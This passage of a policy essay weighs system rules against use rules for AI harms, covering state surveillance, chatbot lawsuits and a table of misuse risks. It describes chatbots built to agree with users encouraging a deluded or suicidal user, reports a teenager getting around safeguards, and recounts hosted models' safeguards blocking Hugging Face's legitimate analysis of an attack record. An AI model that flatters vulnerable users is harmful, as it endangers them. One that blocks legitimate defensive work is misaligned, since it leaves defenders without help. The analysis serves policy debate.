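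A system rule would not help much, because states tend to exempt themselves. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A use rule is still the better choice, but it needs an enforcer outside the agency it restrains. The legislature can write the limits into a statute and require a judge's permission for searches. It can also give an independent inspector access to the logs and let people sue if the government has watched them unlawfully.

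Supporters of the two sides disagree about who should have the power to stop the harm. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy, and the company is indeed unelected. Its terms also bind only its own customers, and it can drop those terms when a contract is worth enough. But if the legislature has set no limits, a supplier's terms may be the only limits. The dispute is a good reason for Congress to decide what the government may do with AI, so that the answer does not depend on bargaining power.

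### Harm to a vulnerable user of a chatbot

Some AI harms depend on both the system's design and the user's state of mind, so a rule that addresses only design or only use misses part of the problem. For example, a chatbot's design may make it tend to agree with people. A programmer who asks it whether his plan for a website is any good may waste a week as a result. A man who believes his neighbours are poisoning him, and asks whether he is right to be afraid, may attack them.

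Prosecutors have alleged both negligence and strict liability, in case one claim fails. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, and eight other states followed in October. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's complaint has ten counts, including both claims.

A chatbot can harm its user without anyone intending it, and the user may be the person least able to see the harm. It would be absurd to punish users for relying on the chatbot. Ordinary users benefit from the same service. A company can repay someone who lost money on a chatbot's bad advice, but it cannot undo a suicide. The company is easy to identify and often has the conversation on file. Control is divided between a few large services and many small companion apps that run on other companies' models.

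Given these answers, both kinds of rule are needed. The system rule should cover the AI system as well as the model, because age checks, alerts to parents and reminders to take a break are features of the product, while a model's tendency to agree with users comes from training. A use rule can add duties for companies that offer a chatbot for a sensitive purpose. If a start-up turns a general model into a "therapist", for example, it should have to show that the product is safe for people who need therapy.

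The tests for such a rule should use long conversations. If each reply to a deluded user has a 1% chance of encouraging the delusion, 99% of replies would pass a test that asks one question at a time. But a conversation with 200 replies would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) of containing at least one bad reply, assuming the chances are independent. The risk could be higher if the model becomes more agreeable as the conversation goes on.

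People disagree about whether the user can prevent the harm. OpenAI argues in the Raine case that the teenager broke its terms and got around its safeguards. That argument is stronger for a healthy adult who ignores a clear warning than for a child, so a legislature could impose strict duties to protect children and leave adults more choice. But an adult customer in the middle of a breakdown also appears to have made a choice.

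### Five more harms

The table below applies the same questions to five other harms. In deliberate misuse, the user could prevent the harm by not committing the crime, so the useful answer is usually who else could stop it. An asterisk marks a harm for which informed people dispute at least one answer.

| Harm | Needs intent? | Can the user see and prevent it? | Lawful uses? | Can anyone undo or pay for it? | Who else can stop it? | Can the authorities find the wrongdoer? | Rule and reason |
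|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse* | Usually | Yes, but the attacker wants it | Many, but few people need the dangerous abilities | No | A few developers and the suppliers of DNA | Perhaps, but too late | Mainly a system rule, because punishment would come after an outbreak that nobody can undo. |
| Cyberattack* | Usually | Yes, but the attacker wants it | Many, including defence | Often, at great cost | A few developers, until open models catch up | Rarely | Both, because defenders need the same abilities and attackers are hard to catch. |
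| Sexual imagery | Usually | Yes | None for tools built to abuse, many for general ones | Hardly, once copies spread | App makers and websites | Sometimes | Both, because the law can ban the abusive tools outright but has to rely on safeguards and penalties for the rest. |
| Fraud | Yes | Yes, but the swindler wants it | Many | Usually, if someone recovers the money | Banks, email services and model hosts | Rarely, if the gang is abroad | Mainly a use rule, because a model often cannot tell a fraudulent letter from an honest one. |
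| Autonomous weapons* | No | Yes, if the weapon is predictable | Some, against military objects | No | States and arms makers | Sometimes | Both, because some weapons are unfit for any battlefield and others only for a city. |

People disagree about who is best placed to stop biological misuse. The 2025 laboratory trial found that AI gave novices little help, which suggests that the practical work is the hard part. On that view, the law should concentrate on companies that make DNA to order, which could check their customers and what those customers want to make. People who put more weight on the computer-based trial, in which AI helped novices a great deal, would rather regulate AI developers. A legislature could do both without settling the dispute. Checks on DNA orders would work whether the buyer used a hosted model, an open model or no model, and safeguards on models might deter someone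 before they order DNA.

The dispute about cyberattacks concerns how much the lawful uses are worth. Hugging Face needed one of those uses in July, when its staff tried to analyse the record of the break-in with hosted models. The models' safeguards blocked them because the record was full of real attack commands, so they had to run GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. Hugging Face does not regard this as an argument against safeguards, but it advises other companies to have a capable model ready before an attack. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme. A rule that requires safeguards should also require developers to vet likely defenders in advance, because a company under attack can't wait for approval.

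The debate over autonomous weapons is about whether a commander can foresee and prevent unlawful harm. The ICRC thinks a commander can't do so if the weapon keeps learning after activation. It also doubts that weapons that target people have enough lawful uses to justify the risk. Russia considers existing law sufficient. A government that agrees with the ICRC on either point has reason to ban the weapons concerned, while one that rejects both will want only limits on where and how commanders use them.

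People disagree less about sexual imagery and fraud. Hardly anyone defends a tool built to make child sexual abuse images, or wants to ban language models because fraudsters use them to write letters. The disputes are about how good the safeguards in a general image tool must be, and how closely a company that hosts a model should monitor its customers.
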